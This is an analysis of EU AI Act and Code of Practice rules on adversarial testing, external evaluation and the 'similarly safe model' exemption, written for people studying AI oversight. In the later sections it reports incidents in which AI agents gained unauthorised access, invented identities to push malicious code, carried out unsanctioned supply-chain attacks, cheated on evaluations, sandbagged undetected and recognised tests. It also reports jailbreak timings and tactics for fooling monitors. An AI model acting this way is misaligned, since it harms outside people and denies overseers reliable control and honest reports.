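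The testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. Good prompts and common software may be enough if the risk scenario involves a student working alone, but if it involves an organised group with its own programmers, the testers must be able to do what those programmers could do. They must also match the setting in which the model is expected to be used, so a model that will have a web browser needs one during the test.

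This elicitation comes close to adversarial testing because the team has to consider what someone misusing the model could achieve. But the team can do it with an ordinary benchmark. For example, it might put a fixed set of biology questions to a version of the model without refusal training, add search tools and record the best score. The elicitation would be thorough even though nobody tried to break through a safeguard.

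Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A relevant doctorate, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' experience in the field would each indicate that an evaluator is qualified. Teams also need enough computing power, staff and engineering support, and adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

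Teams must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. The appendix suggests that 20 business days or more will suit most risks and methods. The attack in a bank's threat-led penetration test must last at least three times as long. The 20 days are an example rather than a minimum, so a shorter evaluation does not automatically depart from the Code, but a signatory that allowed its team only three days would need to explain why.

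### Attacks on the safeguards

Appendix 3.3 contains the clearest requirement for adversarial testing. It covers safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Evaluations must assess how well these mitigations work, "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The glossary's definition of "including" makes testing under adversarial pressure part of the minimum requirement.

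In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further on examples of harmful answers until it stops refusing. The attack requires access to the model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service, so it matters most for models that anyone can download. Jailbreaking requires only the ability to send messages. Measure 5.1 likewise requires the mitigations themselves to be "sufficiently robust" against the same kinds of attack, given how the provider releases the model.

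The extent of the testing depends on how much the provider relies on the mitigations. Suppose a model can explain how to produce a nerve agent, and its provider considers it acceptable only because it refuses to do so. The provider must then attack those refusals broadly and deeply. Suppose another provider finds that its model cannot explain the process even without safeguards and with the best elicitation. That provider's conclusion about the risk hardly depends on refusals, so it can test them much more lightly.

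That is a reasonable way to spend testers' time, but it means the second provider relies heavily on its finding that the model lacks the capability. Testing under Appendix 3.3 checks whether someone can get past the safeguards. The capability finding comes instead from the evaluations under Measure 3.2, where red teaming is only one example of a method.

### Lighter tests between the full assessments

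A provider may change a model many times before and after release, and a full assessment after each change would be slow. Measure 1.2 therefore combines two levels of evaluation.

Throughout the model's life, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, that do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. Each signatory chooses the trigger points, such as a certain date, a certain amount of training or a new group of users getting access, and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. If a lighter evaluation, a serious incident or monitoring after release reveals a problem, the signatory widens or deepens the assessment, or carries out a full one.

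In the full process, signatories identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and mitigate them further if they are not. Signatories must complete this process before they place the model on the market, and repeat it when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. For their most capable models, they must also repeat it at least every six months, subject to exceptions. They can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

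Suppose a provider runs an automated set of questions after each tenth of a model's training and a full assessment before release. Three months later, it wants to let the model control users' computers. If this would materially change what the model can do and undermine the reasoning in the earlier assessment, the provider must complete a new full assessment before making the feature available. It could probably rely on the earlier assessment if it were only correcting the model's punctuation.

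The lighter evaluations supplement the full process. The full process does not have to include red teaming of the model's capabilities either, because Measure 3.2 also applies there, with the same list of examples.

### Red teams that target the company

Appendix 4.5 also mentions red teaming, in its older sense of an attack on an organisation's defences. Signatories must protect their models from theft, and one listed measure is "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" to check who can get into the company's networks and buildings. A team might try to copy a model's parameters.

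This is a listed security measure rather than an example, so the wording is firmer than in Measure 3.2. Signatories can deviate from it only if they achieve the same objective by other means. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one that anyone can already download. Red-teaming a provider's network also does not test the model itself, which customers may still be able to jailbreak even if it is well protected from theft.

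### The two texts side by side

The Code cites the relevant parts of the Act beside each commitment. For risk analysis, which includes model evaluations, it cites all of Article 55(1) and recital 114. It does not label any measure as implementing the adversarial testing duty in point (a), so the following comparison matches the texts by subject.

| Subject | AI Act | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of the model | Required by Article 55(1)(a) | One of the example methods in Measure 3.2 |
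| Open-ended testing | Not mentioned | Required |
| Red teaming of the model | An example of adversarial testing in Annex XI | An example of an evaluation method |
| Attacks on safeguards | Not mentioned separately | Required, to an extent that depends on the provider's reliance on them |
| Quality | Standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art | At least state-of-the-art evaluations, with standards for rigour, elicitation and resources |
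| Timing | "In particular" before first release, according to the recital | Full assessment before release and at certain later points, with lighter tests throughout |
| Length | Not specified | Adequate time, with 20 business days as an example |
| Risk assessment | Required by Article 55(1)(b), with no named method | A process of identification, analysis, decision and mitigation |
| Records | Documentation of the adversarial testing, with further details in Annex XI | All relevant evaluation results, with a description of how the provider obtained them |

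The Code is also more specific about what the AI Office sees. Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the Office a Model Report that describes each relevant evaluation and how the testers scored it. The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the Office can request more. Officials should therefore be able to read some of the attempts if a red team attacked the model, or see which methods the provider used instead if none did.

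## Who must test: outside evaluators and the exceptions

A developer that finds a serious danger in its own model may have to delay the release, so it has a reason not to search thoroughly. Its testers may also share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the model. An outside evaluator has less at stake and may bring different methods, but insiders usually know the model better and can test it for longer. The Code of Practice calls for both internal and outside testing.

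A 2026 case shows how insiders can miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth in August, in a set of records that its search had missed and that it noticed while gathering material to share with the evaluation group METR. The prospect of an outside review led Anthropic's staff to look again, though METR did not discover the incident itself.

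### The duty to bring in outsiders

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, written by Samwald and colleagues, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations in addition to their own as part of the full risk assessment. The outside evaluators must conduct evaluations themselves, not just read and comment on the developer's results. They do not have to use red teaming to look for dangerous capabilities, since the Code again treats it as an example. The signatory still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

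An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for its management, and if it reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. A fee for one job probably does not create financial dependence. The Code sets no percentage of income above which an evaluator counts as dependent, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

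To be qualified, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential information it needs to see. The signatory chooses the evaluator and explains the choice to the AI Office in its Model Report, whereas a financial authority can object to a bank's testers before the bank hires them.

Without the evaluators' permission, the signatory may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers. A developer that could study the questions might train its next model to pass the test.

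One of the two exceptions applies if the signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies. The signatory may still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code does not define "early", but it suggests keeping the call open for 20 business days and allowing at least another 20 for most evaluations. A developer that opens its call a month before release therefore leaves no time for the tests, and its search would hardly be early. It also should not be able to rely on the exception after offering evaluators three days and poor access, because it has to provide adequate time and access to anyone it appoints. Nobody has to approve the use of the exception in advance, so the AI Office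 would have to notice any misuse.

### When a model counts as similarly safe or safer

The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer model", one that the signatory judges to pose no materially greater risk than an earlier "safe reference model". The signatory compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a new model may need outside evaluation for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

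A model can serve as a reference if it meets three conditions:

- **History.** It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- **Visibility.** The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. Another company's model qualifies if the signatory has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.
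- **No warning signs.** There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass a comparison, also with three conditions:

- **Scenarios.** The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- **Scores.** On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state-of-the-art, the new model scores no higher than the reference "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
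- **Characteristics.** No known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

Benchmarks can be imprecise, and a signatory may know too little about the reference model. The Code therefore requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin", without specifying how wide, when the signatory judges the scores, the model characteristics and how much it knows about the reference model.

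If a model qualifies, the signatory does not have to get an outside evaluation for that risk before release or give outsiders the special access described below after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report and may not have to publish a summary of the report.

The exemption mainly removes outside checks. The signatory still has to carry out its own full assessment and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

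If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. For example, if a new prompting technique gets the reference model to give dangerous help, the newer model can remain on sale for those six months without outside evaluation. But if the same technique works on the newer model, the signatory must also update that model's risk assessment within a "reasonable" time, and must restrict or withdraw the model if necessary to keep the risk acceptable.

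### Eight models, each slightly better than the last

Suppose outside evaluators have tested model A, which scores 60% on a biology benchmark of 500 questions. The provider has decided that a score of 70% would signal an unacceptable risk. It then releases seven more models, each scoring 1.5 percentage points higher than the one before.

| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over A |
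|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | | |
| B | 61.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| C | 63.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| D | 64.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| E | 66.0% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |
| F | 67.5% | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| G | 69.0% | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |
| H | 70.5% | 1.5 points | 10.5 points |

If the provider may compare each model with the one before it, it can call every gain minor, and no model after A needs outside testing. If it must always compare with A, B probably qualifies for the exception and C is debatable. By F or G, it would be very hard to argue that nothing material has changed.

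Measurement error makes small gains easy to dismiss. For a model that answers about 60% of 500 independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

It is about 3.1 points for the difference between two such models, so B's measured gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance. A provider might therefore claim that B is no better than A, and a smaller, noisier benchmark would make that claim easier to make.

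The safety margin should count against exempting B, because B's true gain could also be larger than the measured gain. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.5 + 1.645 × 3.1 ≈ 6.6 points. If the provider thinks a gain of more than 3 points would matter, 500 questions are too few to rule that out. It would need about 5,700, or somewhat fewer if it compares the two models question by question. A provider that takes the safety margin seriously would struggle to exempt B on this benchmark alone.

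### Can an exempt model become the next reference?

The provider may compare C with B only if B, as a newer reference model, has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". It is unclear whether B meets this condition, because it lawfully skipped the outside evaluation.

The provider could argue that B went through every step that applied to it. Appendix 2 does not expressly bar exempt models from becoming references, though the drafters could easily have added such a rule.

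The better argument is that B has not completed the full process. When a reference model loses its status, the signatory must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for the model that relied on it. This wording treats exempted parts as belonging to the full process, so if outside evaluation is one of those parts, B still has to undergo it to complete the process. Under its preamble, the Code is also to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A chain of exemptions that let ever more capable models skip outside evaluation would defeat that aim.

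Still, a signatory could adopt the looser reading in good faith. An added sentence stating that an exempt model cannot serve as a reference would rule out that reading.

Even on the looser reading, risk could not keep rising without limit. The provider must assess every model against the risk thresholds it has set, so H's score of 70.5% should stop the release or force the provider to add safeguards. But if the threshold is too high, or the provider's testers have failed to bring out what the model can do, no outsider will have had a chance to notice since A.

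Another gap is that models on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as references even if nobody ever assessed them under the Code, provided they meet the other two conditions. This gap matters less with every release, because the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than a model from early 2025 and are unlikely to match its scores.

### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. Evaluators get the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. They can use the version with the fewest safeguards to find out what someone could obtain by stealing or jailbreaking the model.

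The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not intentionally disrupting the service and not using their findings as threats. The signatory can delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publicizing a flaw would make it more dangerous.

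This duty is to give outside evaluators access, but no one is required to use it. Evaluators decide what to test, so they could spend months on red teaming or run a single benchmark. They also start too late to influence the original release, although their findings can trigger a new assessment.

### How the external duty changed between drafts

Industry submissions on the drafts called outside evaluation voluntary because the Act allows internal testing. They had a point about the law, since neither Article 55 nor recital 114 requires outside testers. The Code goes further than the Act on outside evaluation, although it is less strict on adversarial testing. But the Code is itself voluntary, and legal permission to test internally does not make internal testing sufficient for every dangerous model.

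Civil society groups wanted a stricter requirement for outside evaluation. In March 2025 the human rights organisation WITNESS objected that the third draft left too much room for exemptions based on a company's internal expertise or on "similarly safe" models. It called these concessions unprecedented in the regulation of other industries and asked for third-party assessment by default for all general-purpose models.

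The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more positive about the same draft. It welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from external assessment, but complained that the Code's safeguards as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft. The institute was comparing the draft with the previous one, whereas WITNESS was comparing it with the rule it wanted.

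The final Code includes part of what WITNESS wanted. It has no exemption for internal expertise, so a developer with an excellent in-house team must still look for outside evaluators, but it keeps the exemption for similarly safe models.

This seems a reasonable compromise for small updates. Requiring a new external evaluation of a model that differs from its predecessor only in tone would waste scarce experts' time. The compromise is much less reasonable if exempt models can become references.

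### What access evaluators get

Outside evaluators often get only days with a model and little information about how it works, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for an evaluation.

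Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, sometimes its written reasoning, and minimal information | A minor update or low systemic risk | Best practice |
| Grey-box | A limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
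| White-box | Full access to the internal workings, the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative |

The Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-theart", which under this scheme suggests that a full assessment needs grey-box access or better. Black-box access seems best suited to minor updates, many of which would be exempt from outside evaluation anyway.

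More access lets evaluators repeat tests and investigate odd results, which helps them find dangers they would otherwise miss and avoid false alarms. But they may also be able to work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words, and those who work for several companies could carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and legal agreements, as other industries do.

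The Code's condition on information security matters in practice because attackers can target evaluators too. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The largest Western developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all took part in an outside pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outside evaluators can get much less access in routine pre-release tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an ordinary programming interface, with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and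 reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model without its usual cyber safeguards, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

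On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese-language report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and most details of model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand the removal of certain kinds of information and makes the final decision on what qualifies. METR may say publicly what access it had.

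Whether such evaluators are independent is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it shares a building with some AI company staff, has social ties to them and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The Code's definition does not mention friendships, but it does expect suitable conflict of interest policies.

METR has its own funding, with about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Accenture, a consulting firm, also evaluates Anthropic's models, and Anthropic funds that work directly, according to 春夏冬. Accenture is too large to depend on one client for survival, but the two companies are also building up their capabilities together, which makes it harder to tell whether they operate independently.

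### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes its own assessment of the risks from its models. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published a review of that part of the assessment on 20 October.

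The reviewers had agreed to the work before the October announcement and did not have the new access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

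They agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. According to 春夏冬, one of their objections was that the benchmark Anthropic used to judge whether a model could evade its internal monitoring did not cover some tactics, such as convincing the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Real incidents later involved such tactics.

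Examples in the internal report also led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One of their main recommendations was to red-team the monitoring system from end to end.

This shows what an outside evaluator can add. Anthropic and METR reached the same rating, but readers who want to know whether next year's models will be safe need to know whether that rating depends on safeguards or on the limits of current models. The review would probably not satisfy Appendix 3.5, however, because METR mainly examined the company's case instead of running a full set of model evaluations.

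Deeper access led to a different problem in November. The evaluators saw extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

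METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, so readers know that much of the evidence is missing but cannot check it. The AI Office might not be able to check it either. Signatories must send the Office their own Model Reports unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise, but they need to include outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

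## What is missed when lighter tests replace adversarial ones

A provider that skips red teaming can still assess its model with benchmarks, published research and monitoring after release. These methods are usually cheaper and find many real problems, but they are much worse than red teaming at showing what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Many well-known benchmarks measure other things, and an average score can hide the rare failure that an attacker looks for.

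### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) measured how well common benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the Code of Practice lists as relevant to systemic risk. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests.

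Experts classified 597 of the questions by hand to check Gemini's labels. Cohen's kappa between Gemini and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to trust the broad pattern, but not every small count.

| Capability in the Code | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 | 4.9% |
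| Long-term planning, forecasting or strategy | 851 | 0.44% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 | 0.33% |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 0.14% |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 | 0.10% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 0.09% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.009% |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.006% |
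| Acting autonomously | 5 | 0.003% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

Even the first row is misleading, because most of its 9,502 questions only describe something visual in words, such as a geometry diagram, and the model never has to interpret an image. Without that row, at most 2,194 questions, or about 1.1%, test any capability on the list.

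By contrast, more than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Many are ordinary exam questions, which qualified because a wrong answer is a false statement.

Prandi and colleagues also estimated coverage for the Code's four main risks: 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is far too high because it includes all the questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions test manipulation itself.

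The zeros in the table cover only the general benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied, most of which developers cite in their public reports. Other tests may cover these capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and the confidential tests that outside evaluators run. They also left out SecureBio, a more specialised benchmark, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use it.

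Even self-replication has a benchmark, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of these tasks, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. A developer can therefore close much of the gap by using better benchmarks, but the famous ones are not enough.

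A dashboard from September 2026 comes closer to what the Code asks for. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, grouped 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four main risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 questions. They warn that coverage is still uneven and that the dashboard does not measure legal compliance. Readers may miss that warning, since only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what its scores do not represent.

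### Why an average can hide a weakness

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 99 out of 100 wordings. Someone who picks a wording at random will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who finds the one that works can use it every day and share it online. The danger depends on how hard that wording is to find, which the 99% refusal rate does not measure.

The dashboard gives some idea of how far a model's average result can exceed its worst. Emmerson and colleagues reworded each question in four ways and also placed it in a longer, simulated work situation. Models scored 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted the worst result for each question instead of the average.

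Part of this fall is inevitable, because the lowest of several scores cannot be higher than their average. A human rater who checked a sample of the altered questions also found that about one in six no longer tested the original harm. Still, the worst result is the better guide to security, since attackers can choose the version that works. Even that result may overstate security, because a real attacker can try far more than five versions.

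The same effect appears in tasks that have nothing to do with safety. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions were in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which was how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

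Models tend to fail the same question repeatedly and answer similar questions correctly. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is much higher because the errors are concentrated in particular questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failures in 108 attempts, and the other three variants together accounted for 11.

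The test exaggerates how often models fail in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Miscounting mugs also doesn't show that a model will help build a weapon. But if safeguards fail in the same uneven way, an attacker who finds a weak spot can rely on it, while a tester who tries only neighbouring questions will miss it.

Developers' own security figures also leave the remaining risk unclear. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the remaining 8.5% could be scattered chance failures or a single jailbreak that works every time, which would be very different risks.

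### What published research and monitoring can add

A literature review can help a provider estimate the parts of a risk that lie outside the model, such as how many people have the laboratory skills to turn written instructions into a weapon. It is much less useful for predicting whether a new model's safeguards will hold, because research on one company's model is weak evidence about another's. AISI found that some very recent models gave way to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

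A provider also cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Monitoring can reveal problems that no tester thought of. AISI discovered Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests this way, after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system on 28 July 2026. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

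AISI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, not to see whether an agent would deceive strangers. General security monitoring caught this behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began. The delay shows the main weakness of relying on monitoring, which is that a provider learns about a jailbreak only after someone has used it. If people can download the model and run it on their own computers, the provider may never find out. Monitoring is a good way to catch repeated small frauds, but it is a poor substitute for testing when a single successful misuse could kill many people.

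### What red teams found

By the time of the December 2025 report, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. The time also depends on the type of request. AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

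The experts defeated the model with the 10-minute result using a weakness that was already public, so a benchmark of known jailbreaks could have exposed it. For the model with the seven-hour result, they had to develop a new attack, which a fixed list could not have contained. That model might well have passed a benchmark that the first one failed.

Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to bypass still provide real protection, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

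Attackers' methods have improved since then. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But some defences have become expensive to break. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

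If skilled attackers nearly always jailbreak a model eventually, the time and money they needed are more informative than whether they succeeded, because a jailbreak that takes 10 minutes is available to almost anyone. Adversarial tests can measure that time and money directly, while a benchmark score does not.

Red teams also look for bad behaviour that no user has asked for. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that others depend on. A cybersecurity quiz could show that a model can describe such an attack, but not that it would carry one out without permission.

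### When a red team finds nothing

Adversarial testing has serious limits of its own, and the first is that a clean result may prove very little. The earlier calculation for a model that gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts also works for rarer failures. If each independent attempt has only a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard, a team needs far more attempts:

| Attempts | Calculation | Chance of finding the flaw |
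|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 − 0.999^100 | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 − 0.999^3,000 | 95.0% |

If a safeguard fails about once in every 1,000 attempts, a team that makes 100 attempts will miss the flaw about nine times out of ten. Even 3,000 attempts leave a 5% chance of missing it. If users made a million similar attempts, the safeguard would fail about 1,000 times.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true of red teaming. Three thousand variations on one idea are not 3,000 independent attempts, so they would have a lower chance of finding the flaw. Skilled testers, though, learn from each refusal and raise their odds. If an expert's attempts succeed 2% of the time, 150 of them give the same 95% chance of finding the flaw as 3,000 attempts at 0.1%. A provider's claim that its red team found no jailbreak therefore means little unless the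 provider also reports how many attempts the team made and how skilled its members were.

The amount of computing power also matters, both for benchmarks and for red teaming. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, reports that on about 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks, AI agents succeeded only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a larger token limit lets an agent work for longer on each task.

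AISI also estimated the longest cyber tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human would need. The estimate was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a developer had set its danger threshold at eight hours, the test with the lower limit would have put the models well below it. More computing does not always help, however, and on a health benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

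Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic scorer may credit a model with a skill when the model has found a shortcut instead, so someone needs to read the records of what it did.

### Models that recognise a test

A red team learns less if the model detects that it is being tested. By December 2025, AISI had confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI had not seen a model do this unprompted, but its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, so the absence of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

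Models have since become better at working out where they are. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which an agent inside an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. A tester who sees good behaviour in those samples cannot be sure it would continue in real use, although a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

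Tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave in deployment, because a model that thinks it is playing a game might behave worse than it would with real customers. After the July incident, AISI could not determine how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional scenario.

The risk that a model will recognize a test is a reason to make adversarial tests more realistic, but little reason to replace them with benchmarks. A red team can disguise a test as ordinary work, whereas an exam-style question hardly resembles anything a customer would write. Many benchmarks are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

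Realistic testing can also be dangerous. To measure the models' full abilities in the July evaluation, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It found no evidence that this caused harm, but admitted that several cases came close. AISI is now tightening its network controls and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Without such precautions, compulsory adversarial testing could cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent, just as a careless penetration test could crash a bank's payment system.

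### Would a duty to test produce box-ticking?

Critics of mandatory testing can argue that firms will buy the cheapest exercise that satisfies the law. A hundred attempts by inexperienced testers would count as adversarial testing in the ordinary sense, but would probably miss the 0.1% flaw in the calculation above. Worse, the clean report might reassure customers and officials while the firm's best safety staff spend their time on paperwork.

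FAR.AI's results could support this view, since the AI Act's duty to conduct adversarial testing had covered newly released models for almost a year when attacks succeeded against two of the four leading models. But the European Commission could not yet fine anyone for a breach, and although the Act requires providers to test their models, it sets no minimum cost for a successful attack. The results also do not show whether the providers of the weaker models tested carelessly, or tested well and released the models anyway.

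The best argument for even a perfunctory attack is that it can catch the easiest flaws. AISI's experts needed only 10 minutes to defeat one leading model using a publicly known weakness. A contractor who only worked through a list of known jailbreaks might have found it too. More people can exploit easy flaws than hard ones, so finding the easy ones is useful even if the test misses all the others.

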